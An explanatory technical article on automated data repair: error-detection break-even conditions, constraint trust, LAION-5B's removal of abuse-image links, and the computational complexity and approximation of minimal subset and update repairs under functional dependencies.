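To find the break-even point, let e be the share of cells that are wrong at the start, R the detector's recall and F its false-positive rate. Let c be the share of flagged errors that the program fixes, and b the share of flagged correct cells that it spoils. Repair reduces the number of errors only if

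$$c\,R\,e > b\,F\,(1-e)$$

In the example, the left side is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0063, and the right side is 1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The condition can also be written in terms of the detector's precision P:

$$P > \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the program spoils every correct cell it flags (b = 1) and fixes 70% of the errors it flags (c = 0.7), precision must exceed 0.59 for repair to reduce the number of errors. Improving the fixes alone wouldn't be enough here, because 10,900 errors would remain even if the program fixed every flagged error but still spoiled every flagged correct cell.

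The same software would help on a dirtier table. With the other figures unchanged, repair removes more errors than it adds when more than about 1.6% of the cells are wrong. If 50,000 of the million cells were wrong, repair would reduce that number to 28,000. A program can also improve its results by leaving cells unchanged when it is unsure. In the original example, repair would break even if the program left about 36% of the wrongly flagged cells unchanged and still fixed as many errors.

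A human reviewer could make good use of the original list. It contains 18,900 cells, less than 2% of the table, and almost half of them are errors. Finding 9,000 errors by checking cells at random would take about 900,000 checks. If the reviewer can recognise a correct value, a false flag wastes only the reviewer's time.

In practice, nobody knows the detector's precision on a new table. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that counting the real errors means checking cells by hand or against outside sources. It offers a partial solution for functional dependencies. If the errors fit a certain model and don't exceed a certain number, the flags can be shown to be useful without labeling any cells. But someone still has to justify the two assumptions, and useful flags don't guarantee that a repair program will choose the right values.

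### When the rule is wrong

A mistaken rule can falsely flag many cells at once, and a program that enforces the rule will then change correct data until it fits the rule.

*On the Relative Trust between Inconsistent Data and Inaccurate Constraints* (Beskales, Ilyas and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an employee table with a rule that people with the same surname and given name must have the same income. The rule is meant to catch conflicting records of one person. It may work for Western names, but two of the rows that break it have the same Chinese name and probably belong to different people. Enforcing the rule would give one of them the other's income.

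The alternative is to weaken the rule by adding columns that must also match before it applies:

| Columns that must match | Incomes to change |
|---|---|
| Surname, given name | 3 |
| Surname, given name, birth date | 1 |
| Surname, given name, birth date, phone number | 0 |

Each row of this table gives a consistent result. The choice between them depends on how much one trusts the data relative to the rule, which Beskales and colleagues call relative trust. They represent it by τ, the maximum number of cells the program may change. With τ = 0, the program must leave the data alone and weaken the rule until nothing violates it. With τ = 3, it can keep the original rule and change three incomes.

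Weakening a rule can go too far. If the added column were a unique employee number, no two rows would match, so the rule could never be broken and would catch no errors. Beskales and colleagues therefore allow a larger penalty for adding columns that carry more information. Their program looks for the change to the rules with the smallest penalty at each level of τ and offers the user several results. An earlier method combined changes to data and rules into a single penalty and returned one answer, which fixed the level of trust in advance. Beskales and colleagues object that a rule written by an expert may deserve more trust than one inferred by software from old data.

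*Strength Is Not Value: Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026) finds that, in tests with artificial errors, scoring rules by how well they fit the data does not reliably identify the ones most useful for finding errors. For instance, a rule may hold for 99% of rows while the remaining 1% are legitimate exceptions.

A good rule can also go out of date. *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) points out that correct new records may break existing rules when the process behind the data changes. If a postal service extends a postcode into a second city, a rule that each postcode belongs to one city will start to flag correct addresses, and an automatic repair would replace the second city with the first.

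### Removing illegal images from LAION-5B

Correction can be slow even when an item is almost certainly bad and needs no replacement value, because few people have the authority to check or remove it. This happened with LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to online images with captions. The non-profit LAION compiled the list, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

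*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that the dataset included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

The images were difficult to check because researchers may not legally search for abuse images, as Thiel explained in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). Thiel's team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff were allowed to view them and rule out false positives. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so earlier users of the list may have downloaded illegal images that the team could not detect.

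LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks. The takedown left other people's copies in place. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data.

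Deleting the bad links and publishing the new version would have made those links easy to find. Thiel told Hendrix that the dataset was stored with its full revision history, so anyone could have compared the versions to get a list of links to abuse images.

LAION (2024) describes how it dealt with this. Between February and April 2024, it received lists of fingerprints from Thiel, the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. It compared them with fingerprints it had computed for its own dataset in early 2023, originally to guard against poisoning, so it never had to open a suspect link. It found and removed 2,236 matches. It also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated very likely to be unsafe, roughly 29,000 for every match. Comparing the old and new versions therefore doesn't reveal which of the missing links led to illegal images, but people with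 old copies can use the comparison to clean their copies.

The cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024, more than eight months after the takedown. LAION calls the 2,236 matched links an upper bound, since many were probably dead. But this bound covers only images the partner organisations already knew about. Thiel had guessed the true total might be two to five times what the team found.

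When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, LAION removed all the matching links, although it could confirm the problem for only some of them. Removing a harmless link from a list of billions does little damage, but overwriting a correct cell creates a new error.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that had already been trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in these models, and that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Thiel also thought their ability to produce abuse images came partly from training on both explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children. Removing only the illegal images before training might therefore not have prevented the models from gaining this ability.

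Thiel's report called for distributors to withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face the day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the model had by then been downloaded more than 6 million times in a single month. Another site, Civitai, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives. Stability AI, which had funded the model's training, said it used filtered data for later versions, but this did not remove existing copies of version 1.5. In July 2026, Hugging Face still hosted Comfy-Org's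 *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive containing a file identical to the one Runway had withdrawn.

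## Why is the smallest repair hard to compute?

For many sets of rules, finding the smallest repair is too hard to do reliably on large tables, even if the program ignores whether the repaired values are true.

Checking a rule is fast. To test whether each facility is listed in only one city, a program reads the table once, stores the first city listed for each facility, and reports any later row that lists a different one. A million rows take about a million steps. Checking a proposed repair is just as easy, because the program tests the rules again and adds up the size of the changes.

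Finding the smallest repair can take far longer. A table with 100 rows has 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, which is too many to test one by one. Beskales, Ilyas and Golab, in *Sampling the Repairs of Functional Dependency Violations under Hard Constraints*, list the exponential number of possible repairs among the reasons why violations are hard to resolve. However, a large number of repairs doesn't make the problem hard by itself. If a table contains 50 separate pairs of conflicting rows, there are more than 10^15 ways to delete one row from each pair, but the program only has to delete the row with the lower weight each time. The problem can become hard when rows have several conflicts under different rules, because the best row to delete in one conflict then depends on which rows are deleted in others.

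### The conflict graph

A conflict graph shows how the choices depend on each other. It has one node for each row and an edge between any two rows that together break a rule. (*Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition* (2026) leaves out rows without conflicts, which doesn't affect the answer.) For the office table, the graph has edges between rows 1 and 2 and between rows 1 and 3, but none at row 4.

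A subset repair must delete at least one end of every edge. Graph theorists call a set of nodes that touches every edge a vertex cover, so the smallest subset repair deletes the vertex cover with the lowest total weight. In the office table, row 1 alone is a vertex cover of weight 2, and so are rows 2 and 3 together.

Miao, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *The Computation of Optimal Subset Repairs*, write the same problem as an integer program. Each row i has a weight w and a variable x, which is 1 if the program deletes the row and 0 if it keeps it:

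$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \ge 1 \text{ for every edge } (i,j), \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves it quickly on every graph unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most researchers doubt.

A table's rules limit which graphs can occur, so the smallest repair is easy to compute for some sets of rules. If the only rule is facility → city, rows from different facilities never conflict, and rows from the same facility conflict exactly when their cities differ. For each facility, the program keeps the rows for the city with the greatest total weight. But a table with unlimited columns and rules could produce any graph, since each edge could have its own rule. Miao and colleagues note that the problem is then equivalent to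 vertex cover on general graphs. A real table usually has a fixed set of rules and a growing number of rows, so researchers study how the running time grows with the number of rows for each set of rules.

### An algorithm with three simplifications

Livshits and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds the smallest subset repair for some sets of rules. It uses three simplifications to repeatedly split the table into smaller tables with simpler rules.

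If some column is on the left of every rule (a common left-hand side), the algorithm groups the rows by their value in that column. Rows in different groups can't conflict, so it repairs each group separately and combines the results. All rows in a group have the same value in that column, so the algorithm can drop the column from the rules.

Dropping columns can leave a rule with nothing on its left, such as ∅ → city. This is a consensus rule, which requires all rows to have the same city. The algorithm repairs the rows for each city separately and keeps only the repaired group with the greatest total weight.

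A left-hand-side marriage involves two columns, or sets of columns, that determine each other. The simplification applies if every rule has at least one of the two on its left. For example, a shop might require each buyer to have one email address and each address to belong to one buyer. The algorithm finds the best repair for each combination of buyer and address in the table, then chooses the combinations with the greatest total weight in which no buyer or address appears twice. Suppose the repaired rows weigh 3 for Ana with address a, 4 for Ana with address b, and 3 for Ben with address b. Taking the heaviest combination first gives 4 and rules out the other two, but pairing Ana with a and Ben with b gives 6. This problem is called maximum-weight matching, and fast algorithms exist for solving it.

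The office rules need only the common left-hand side and consensus steps:

| Simplification | Rules that remain | Effect on the table |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | facility → city; facility, room → floor | Rows 1 to 4 |
| Common left-hand side: facility | ∅ → city; room → floor | Splits into HQ (rows 1, 2, 3) and Lab1 (row 4) |
| Consensus: city | room → floor | Splits HQ into Paris (row 1) and Madrid (rows 2, 3) |
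| Common left-hand side: room | ∅ → floor | Splits Madrid into room 322 (row 2) and room 122 (row 3) |
| Consensus: floor | None | No room has two floors left, so nothing more to delete |

The algorithm then compares the two cities for headquarters. Paris has a weight of 2 and Madrid has 1 + 1 = 2, so they tie again and the algorithm can return either repair.

Now suppose the shop has only the rules email → buyer and buyer → address, which have the form A → B and B → C. No column is on the left of both rules, and neither rule has an empty left side. Marriage would require email and buyer to determine each other, but a buyer may have several email addresses. None of the simplifications applies, so the algorithm stops without an answer. Ordinary tables can have this problem, since the rules postcode → city and city → state have the same form.

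Adding a rule can make the problem easier. If the shop also requires buyer → email, the marriage simplification applies and leaves only ∅ → address, which the consensus step removes.

### The line between easy and hard deletions

Whether the algorithm succeeds depends only on the rules, so a program can check this before reading any data. Livshits and colleagues proved that if the algorithm succeeds for a set of rules, it finds the smallest subset repair in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rows. If it gets stuck, the problem is NP-hard. Theorists call this kind of result a dichotomy because it sorts every case into easy or hard.

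In the hard cases, the problem is also APX-complete, even if all rows have equal weight and no two are identical. This means that a fast algorithm can guarantee a repair within some constant factor of the smallest (here, 2), but guaranteeing some smaller factor, still above 1, is NP-hard.

To prove the hard half, Livshits and colleagues first showed that finding the smallest repair is hard for four small sets of rules. They then proved that every other set on which the algorithm gets stuck is at least as hard as one of these four, by translating rows from one table into another. One of the four is {A → C, B → C}. Rewriting each row (a, b, c) as (a, c, b, c) turns any table with these rules into a table with the rules {A → B, C → D}. Two of the new rows conflict exactly when the original rows did, so a fast algorithm for {A → B, C → D} would also solve {A → C, B → C}. A sales table with the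 rules product → price and buyer → email has the form {A → B, C → D}, so its smallest subset repair is hard to compute.

### A logic puzzle written as a table

*The Complexity of Computing a Cardinality Repair for Functional Dependencies* (Livshits and Kimelfeld, 2017) proves that finding the smallest repair is hard for {A → B, B → C} by turning logical formulas into tables. Each formula consists of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not x or y". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true, and nobody knows an algorithm for it that is fast on every formula.

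The table has one row for each variable in each clause. Column A names the clause, column B the variable, and column C the truth value that would make the clause true. Take the formula with the clauses "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z":

| Clause (A) | Variable (B) | Value (C) | In a smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | true | Deleted |
| 1 | y | true | Kept |
| 2 | x | false | Deleted |
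| 2 | y | true | Kept |
| 3 | y | false | Deleted |
| 3 | z | true | Kept |

The rule A → B allows each clause to keep only one variable, the one that makes it true, so at most one row per clause can remain. The rule B → C prevents a variable from being true in one row and false in another. Every clause can therefore keep a row exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Here three rows remain, and they give the solution in which y and z are true and x can be either.

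Adding a fourth clause, "not y or not z", makes the formula unsatisfiable. The first two clauses force y to be true, the third then forces z to be true, and the fourth fails. The table now has eight rows, but a repair can still keep at most three. A program that always found the smallest repair quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly, by counting the rows kept.

Another of the four hard sets, {AB → C, AC → B, BC → A}, requires any two of the three columns to determine the third. In the hardness proof, each row represents a triangle in a graph, and two rows conflict if their triangles share an edge. The largest set of compatible rows is then the largest set of triangles with no shared edges, which is also NP-hard to find.

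Even confirming that a repair is the smallest can be hard. Foto Afrati and Phokion Kolaitis showed in *Repair Checking in Inconsistent Databases* (2009) that this check is coNP-complete for several common classes of rules. A program can quickly confirm that a repair obeys the rules and has size 500, but it may have no quick way to confirm that no smaller repair exists.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

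Livshits and colleagues showed that some limit on approximation exists in every hard case. Later work tried to raise the known limits. The table gives approximation ratios that are NP-hard to beat, according to each paper:

| Core set of rules | Known before 2020 | Miao and colleagues, 2020 | Revised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B, B → C | 67/66 | 17/16 | 143/136 |
| A → C, B → C | 67/66 | 17/16 | 143/136 |
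| AB → C, C → B | 57/56 | 17/16 | 143/136 |
| AB → C, AC → B, BC → A | Some constant above 1 | 69246103/69246100 | 69246103/69246100 |

The same limits carry over to the other hard sets of rules through row translations. The 2023 figures come from *Approximation and inapproximability results on computing optimal repairs* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The ratio of 143/136 is about 1.051, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for these rules can guarantee deleting at most 5% more rows than necessary. The limit for the last set is very weak, since it rules out only algorithms that guarantee less than about one extra deletion for every 23 million necessary ones.

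The proof of 143/136 uses the same kind of table as before, with exactly three variables in each clause, all plain or all negated. A formula with m clauses gives 3m rows. If at most s clauses can be true together, the smallest repair keeps s rows and deletes 3m − s. A repair that costs at most k times as much keeps at least 3m − k(3m − s) rows, and the truth values in those rows make at least that many clauses true. As a share of the maximum s, this is

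$$\frac{3m - k(3m-s)}{s} = 1 - (k-1)\,\frac{3m-s}{s} \ge 1 - \frac{17}{7}(k-1)$$

The last step uses the bound s ≥ 7m/8, which holds because random truth values make a three-variable clause true with probability 7/8. If k is below 143/136, the share is above 7/8. Guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the maximum for these formulas is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can guarantee such a k.

The earlier figure of 17/16, about 1.063, would be a stronger limit, but its published derivation has a gap. At the corresponding step, Miao and colleagues multiply a fraction by 1 − k and use a lower bound on the fraction. Because 1 − k is negative, the step requires an upper bound, which the 2023 version supplies. The figure could still be correct, and would follow if it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which nearly all clauses can be true together from formulas in which only about 7/8 can. The smallest repair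 deletes about 2m rows for the first kind and about 17m/8 for the second, a ratio of 17/16.

### Changing values instead of deleting rows

An update repair can put any value in a cell, including an invented one such as the facility "F01". If some column is on the left of every rule, the smallest update repair is therefore the same size as the smallest deletion repair. Instead of deleting a row, a program can give it an invented value in that column, so that it no longer matches any other row. Conversely, deleting every row that an update repair changes gives a deletion repair that is no larger. So the smallest repair for the office table had size 2 with updates or deletions, and the office rules are easy for both.

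Without such a column, one kind of repair can be easy to compute and the other hard. For the rules product → price and buyer → email, for instance, the smallest repair is easy to compute with updates but hard with deletions. The rules share no columns, so a program can correct prices and emails separately. It gives every row for a product the price with the greatest total weight, then does the same with each buyer's email. It can't choose deletions for each rule separately, because removing a row with a wrong price may also remove a correct email.

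Proofs about deletions don't carry over to updates. When the translation turns a row (a, b, c) into (a, c, b, c), changing c once in the original row means changing two cells in the new one. A program repairing the new table could change only one of those cells, which doesn't correspond to any change in the original. Kimelfeld and Livshits (2026), in *Optimal Repairs for Unary Functional Dependencies*, give this as a central reason why researchers understood updates so much less well than deletions.

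*On Approximating Optimum Repairs for Functional Dependency Violations* (Kolahi and Lakshmanan, 2009) shows that deciding whether updates can repair a table within a given limit on total change is NP-complete. The proof covers the rules {A → B, B → C}. Until 2026, this was the only pattern known to be hard for updates among rules with a single column on the left.

Two attempts to extend the result failed, both involving the rules {A → B, B → A, B → C}, which link each buyer to one email and one address. In 2014, Gribkoff, Van den Broeck and Suciu classed a problem equivalent to deletion under these rules as NP-hard, although it is easy. In 2017, Livshits and colleagues offered a proof for the same rules, but they acknowledged an error in it in the 2020 journal version.

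Miao, Zhang and colleagues gave two arguments that the smallest update repair is hard to compute for {A → C, B → C}. Kimelfeld and Livshits found flaws in both. One argument rewrote the repair problem as vertex cover, which is NP-hard. The proof needed to rewrite vertex cover as the repair problem instead, because an easy problem can also be rewritten as a hard one. The same argument would also imply that {A → C, AB → C} is hard, although a fast algorithm for it exists.

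The other argument builds a table with 3m rows from a formula with m clauses, and its conclusion is that every repair must change at least 2m cells. In this table, rows with the same clause or the same variable must have the same truth value. Setting every truth value to "true" satisfies both rules and changes three cells for each negated clause, while setting every one to "false" changes three for each plain clause. One of these repairs changes at most 1.5m cells, which contradicts the conclusion. The paper's 143/136 limit for updates under these rules relied on the same argument, so it is unproven, but the limit for deletions is unaffected.

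In August 2026, Kimelfeld and Livshits determined when the smallest update repair is easy to compute for sets of rules that each have one column on the left. They divide the rules into groups that share no columns. The repair is easy to compute if, in each group, either all rules have the same column on the left or the group is equivalent to a single pair A → B and B → A. Otherwise, it is NP-hard. Both {A → B, B → A, B → C} and {A → C, B → C} are therefore hard, so the earlier claims were right even though their proofs were wrong.

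The proof for {A → B, B → A, B → C} turns the problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover into a repair problem. For each node v, the table contains many copies of the rows (v, v, 0) and (v, v, 1), with one extra copy of (v, v, 0). The rule B → C requires all of a node's rows to have the same C value, and choosing 1 takes one more change than choosing 0. Each edge between nodes u and v adds many copies of the row (u, v, 1), which break the one-to-one pairing between A and B. A repair has to change each of these rows to match the rows for u or for v, which takes one change if that node's value is 1 and two if it is 0. The smallest repair therefore sets as few nodes to 1 as possible while giving every edge at least one such node, and those nodes form a smallest vertex cover. If the program could delete rows, removing an edge's rows would take the same number of deletions whatever values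 its nodes had, and this difficulty would disappear.

The results for some common patterns are:

| Rules | Smallest subset repair | Smallest update repair |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | Easy | Easy |
| A → B, B → A | Easy | Easy |
| The office rules | Easy | Easy |
| A → B, C → D | NP-hard | Easy |
| A → B, B → A, B → C | Easy | NP-hard (proved in 2026) |
| A → B, B → C | NP-hard | NP-hard (proved in 2009) |
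| A → C, B → C | NP-hard | NP-hard (proved in 2026) |

For rules with several columns on the left, researchers have so far classified only some cases of repair by updates as easy or hard. If the rules all share a column on the left, the dichotomy between easy and hard cases for deletions also applies to updates. For instance, the rules "state, city → zip" and "state, zip → country" share "state", and the smallest repair is hard to compute for them with either deletions or updates.

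### Exact answers for real tables

NP-hardness describes the worst case. The tables in these proofs encode difficult puzzles, but the conflicts in a real table may fall into many small, independent groups that a program can solve separately. A group in which every two rows conflict is trivial, because the program keeps the row with the largest weight and deletes the rest.

The difficulty also depends more on the number of deletions than on the size of the table. A program can pick any conflict, try deleting each of its two rows in turn, and repeat this with the conflicts that remain. If the smallest repair deletes k rows, this search finds it after trying at most 2^k combinations of choices. That is about a million for 20 deletions, which is manageable even in a very large table, but this simple search is impractical for 200 deletions in one connected group.

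Integer programming software can often run faster than such a search, though it may still take exponential time on some tables. *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair* (2025) uses it to compute exact repairs, with a definition of the best repair that also takes into account statistical dependencies between columns. The paper also presents faster approximate methods and reports experiments on several real datasets.

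### The smallest repair and the most probable one

Sometimes the smallest repair is what the user wants. Miao and colleagues describe a company whose list of suppliers is correct but no longer fits its policy. Each vendor may now work on only one subsystem, and each part of a subsystem must come from one vendor. If the weights are vendor ratings, the smallest subset repair is the permitted plan with the highest total rating. In the example, it keeps 17.9 of the 31.6 rating points, while another permitted plan keeps 15.0.

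When the table contains errors, a low cost is useful only if it makes a repair more likely to be true. Livshits and colleagues identify one situation in which it does. Suppose each row is correct with a known probability p above one half, independently of the others. The most probable set of correct rows that obeys the rules is then the smallest subset repair with the weights

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

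A row with a 90% chance of being correct weighs log 9, twice as much as a row with a 75% chance, which weighs log 3. The office weights of 2, 1 and 1 would therefore be right if row 1 had a 90% chance of being correct and rows 2 and 3 each had a 75% chance. Given that the correct rows must obey the rules, there is a 36% chance that only row 1 is correct and a 36% chance that rows 2 and 3 are both correct. In the remaining 28% of cases, row 1 is wrong and so is at least one of rows 2 and 3. So even with ideal weights, either smallest repair has a 64% chance of being wrong.

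Real errors are often not independent either. If someone copied rows 2 and 3 from the same outdated directory, the two rows should count as one piece of evidence for Madrid, but the formula would count them twice.

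## Which approximate repairs come with a guarantee?

Even when the smallest repair is NP-hard to find, some fast algorithms guarantee a repair that is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one's size. This multiple is the algorithm's approximation ratio.

### Deleting at most twice as much as necessary

Reuven Bar-Yehuda and Shimon Even published a simple algorithm with a ratio of 2 in 1981. They designed it for weighted vertex cover, but Livshits and colleagues point out that it works for subset repair under any set of functional dependencies, since a subset repair has to delete a vertex cover of the conflict graph. It has three steps:

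1. Give each row a balance equal to its weight.
2. Go through the conflicts one at a time. For each conflict, subtract the smaller of the two rows' balances from both.
3. Delete every row whose balance has reached zero.

Each conflict leaves at least one of its rows at zero, so the deletions resolve all the conflicts. The office table has two conflicts:

| Step | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Subtracted from each row |
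|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| Conflict between rows 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict between rows 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm deletes all three rows at a cost of 4, while the smallest repair costs 2.

It can never do worse than this. Let δ be the amount subtracted for a conflict. A deleted row has lost its whole weight through subtractions, and each subtraction takes δ from two rows, so the deletions cost at most twice the sum of the δs. Any repair must also delete at least one row from every conflict. Since no row loses more than its weight, the rows that a repair deletes must together weigh at least the sum of the δs. Therefore

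$$\sum \delta \;\le\; \text{lowest cost} \;\le\; \text{algorithm's cost} \;\le\; 2\sum \delta$$

A program can improve the result by putting back any deleted row that doesn't conflict with the remaining rows. If it tries row 1 first, row 1 returns, rows 2 and 3 stay deleted, and headquarters is in Paris. If it tries row 2 first, rows 2 and 3 both return and headquarters is in Madrid. In either repair, the deleted rows have a total weight of 2. The δs also add up to 2, which proves that no repair has a lower total weight.

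Putting deleted rows back often helps, but it doesn't improve the guarantee. Suppose a shop has the rules product → price and buyer → email. Each of 100 buyers ordered a kettle for 30 euros under one email address and a toaster for 20 euros under another. One other person ordered a kettle for 35 euros, and another ordered a toaster for 25. If all rows have equal weight and the algorithm starts with the conflicting email addresses, it deletes all 200 orders from the 100 buyers. It can't put any of them back, because each conflicts with one of the two remaining orders. The smallest repair deletes only 101 rows, namely the 35-euro kettle and the 100 toasters at 20 euros.

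### Lowering the ratio with linear programming

Miao and colleagues found an algorithm with a better ratio when there are few rules. It takes the integer program for subset repair and lets each row's variable be a fraction between 0 (keep) and 1 (delete). This gives a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The linear program's minimum is never higher than the integer program's, because every real repair is still a permitted solution.

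The linear program always has an optimal solution in which every variable is 0, ½ or 1. For example, if one buyer has three orders of weight 1, each with a different email address, the solution gives each order ½. The total is 1.5, although a real repair has to delete two orders.

The algorithm keeps the rows at 0 and deletes the rows at 1. If it also deleted all the rows at ½, the total weight deleted would be at most twice the linear program's minimum, which again gives a ratio of 2. To improve on this, it divides the table into p groups with no conflicts inside any group, and keeps the rows at ½ from the group where their total weight is greatest. This saves at least 1/p of the total weight of all the rows at ½, so the ratio falls to 2 − 2/p.

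This only helps if p is small, and a buyer with 50 email addresses would require 50 groups. The algorithm therefore begins by looking for three rows that all conflict with each other under the same rule. It subtracts the smallest of their weights from all three and deletes any row that reaches zero. Any repair must delete at least two of the three, so this step costs at most 1.5 times what is necessary. Once no such triples remain, each buyer has at most two addresses, and two groups are enough for each rule. With σ rules, the table needs at most 2^σ groups, and the ratio is

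$$2 - \frac{2}{2^{\sigma}} = 2 - \frac{1}{2^{\sigma-1}}$$

The guarantee is 1.5 for two rules, 1.75 for three and 1.875 for four. For two rules, 1.5 is still far above the limit of about 1.05 that researchers have proved for the common hard patterns. In the kettle example, the linear program's solution has no fractions and is the smallest repair.

Miao and colleagues also improve the ratio for tables in which many values conflict. In their example, an election table lists four vote counts for a candidate called Brown in the same county: 541, 546, 560 and 550. If each row's weight is its vote count, any repair must delete a weight of at least 1,637. Deleting all four rows removes 2,197, only 1.34 times as much. A second version of the algorithm deletes such clusters before running the linear program, tries several thresholds for what counts as a cluster, and returns the result that deletes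 the least weight.

They tested both versions on three tables with 10,000 to 40,000 rows and two or four rules. On average, both produced smaller repairs than Bar-Yehuda and Even's algorithm but took longer because they had to solve a linear program. The second version was not much better than the first.

These tests don't show that the algorithms can find errors. For two of the tables, the researchers added the errors themselves. They then gave the damaged rows weights between 0 and 0.3 and all other rows weights between 0.7 and 1, so the weights already separated the damaged rows from the correct ones.

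### From deletions to new values

An algorithm for subset repair, which deletes rows, can also produce an update repair, which changes values. The method of Livshits and colleagues first chooses the smallest set of columns that includes at least one column from the left side of every rule. For the rules email → buyer and buyer → address, these columns are email and buyer. The method then runs the subset repair algorithm, but instead of deleting a row, it writes an invented value in each of that row's chosen columns.

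If there are m chosen columns, each deletion becomes m changed cells. The smallest subset repair never costs more than the smallest update repair, so the ratio is at most 2m, or 4 in this example. The journal version of Miao and colleagues' work, *Approximation and inapproximability results on computing optimal repairs*, uses their linear-programming algorithm for the deletions. This lowers the ratio to

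$$m\left(2 - \frac{1}{2^{\sigma-1}}\right)$$

which is 3 for the same two rules. Both ratios grow at most linearly with the number of columns.

Kolahi and Lakshmanan's earlier method for updates has an approximation ratio of (c + 2)(2l − 1), where l is the largest number of columns on the left side of any rule. For each column, there is a smallest number of columns needed to include at least one from every set of columns that determines it, and c is the largest of these numbers.

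Livshits and colleagues give two families of rules that show why neither method is always better. With 20 rules in the first family and 12 in the second, the ratios are:

| Rules | Ratio through deletions (2m) | Kolahi and Lakshmanan's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A₀A₁ → B₀, A₁A₂ → B₁, and so on up to A₁₉A₂₀ → B₁₉ | 20 | 9 |
| A₀A₁…A₁₀ → B₀, B₀ → C, and B₁ → A₀ up to B₁₀ → A₀ | 24 | 252 |

They suggest running both methods and keeping the cheaper repair, which then has the better of the two guarantees.

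However, the method based on deletions is a poor way to correct training data. It replaces a customer's name and email address with invented ones, so the table satisfies the rules but the row no longer describes a real customer. Deleting the row would at least avoid training a model on made-up values.

### Choosing among repairs of similar cost

Two recent papers present methods meant to choose repairs that are more likely to be true, and prove something about the result. *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair*, from December 2025, uses 12 electricity bills from Shanghai to illustrate the problem. Three December bills give different outdoor temperatures (20, 8 and 24 °C), and two summer bills charge the same amount for different usage. Any smallest repair deletes two of those December bills and one of those summer bills, so there are six smallest repairs.

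The two summer bills work out at 0.90 and 0.64 per unit of electricity. Most other bills are between 0.62 and 0.75, so the first is probably wrong. The paper's method looks for such patterns automatically by training small regression models on rows without conflicts. These models predict how much two rows should differ in one column given their differences in the others. Rows that fit the predictions get higher scores, and the method looks for the repair whose remaining rows have the highest total score.

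The exact integer program is too slow for large tables, so the paper also uses a linear program and tightens it step by step. For example, if the linear program assigns ½ to each of the three December bills, the method adds a requirement that at most one of them remain and solves the program again. In the tests, it never needed more than five rounds. The answer is provably exact if the conflicts form only simple chains and separate groups in which every pair of rows conflicts, and if the linear program returns the usual type of solution.

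For other tables, the guarantee is much weaker. The remaining rows have at least η × u times the best possible score, where u is the share of rows without conflicts and η is the lowest score for any pair of rows divided by the highest. A program that deleted every row with a conflict would satisfy the same bound, so the bound is little evidence that the method chooses well between conflicting rows.

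The paper also offers a faster method, which randomly picks a row to delete from each conflict, with the lower-scoring row more likely to be deleted. Its guarantee is even weaker. If some row has ten conflicts, the guaranteed expected score is at most about one two-millionth of the best.

Despite this, both methods did well on two tables with real errors, Flights (2,376 rows) and Rayyan (1,000 rows describing articles). The F1 scores measure how well the deleted rows match the rows that contain errors:

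| Method | F1, Flights | F1, Rayyan | Seconds, Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues' linear program | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.8 |
| Earlier method that keeps rows similar to many others | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.5 |
| Random choice guided by scores | 0.870 | 0.832 | 0.1 |
| Linear program with scores and added requirements | 0.875 | 0.834 | 32.0 |

Miao and colleagues' algorithm is the only one of the four designed to limit how much is deleted, and it has the lowest F1 on both tables. The random method is almost as accurate as the best one, although its guarantee is practically worthless. The two new methods also did better than the others on tables of 200,000 and one million rows with artificial errors.

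*Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition*, from January 2026, splits the conflict graph into parts with no conflicts between them and repairs each part separately. It gives higher penalties to rows that have many conflicts or little resemblance to rows without conflicts. A greedy method called PPIS goes through the rows from lowest to highest penalty and keeps each one that doesn't conflict with a row it has already kept, but it has no guarantee. The other method, MICO, uses an integer program with a time limit.

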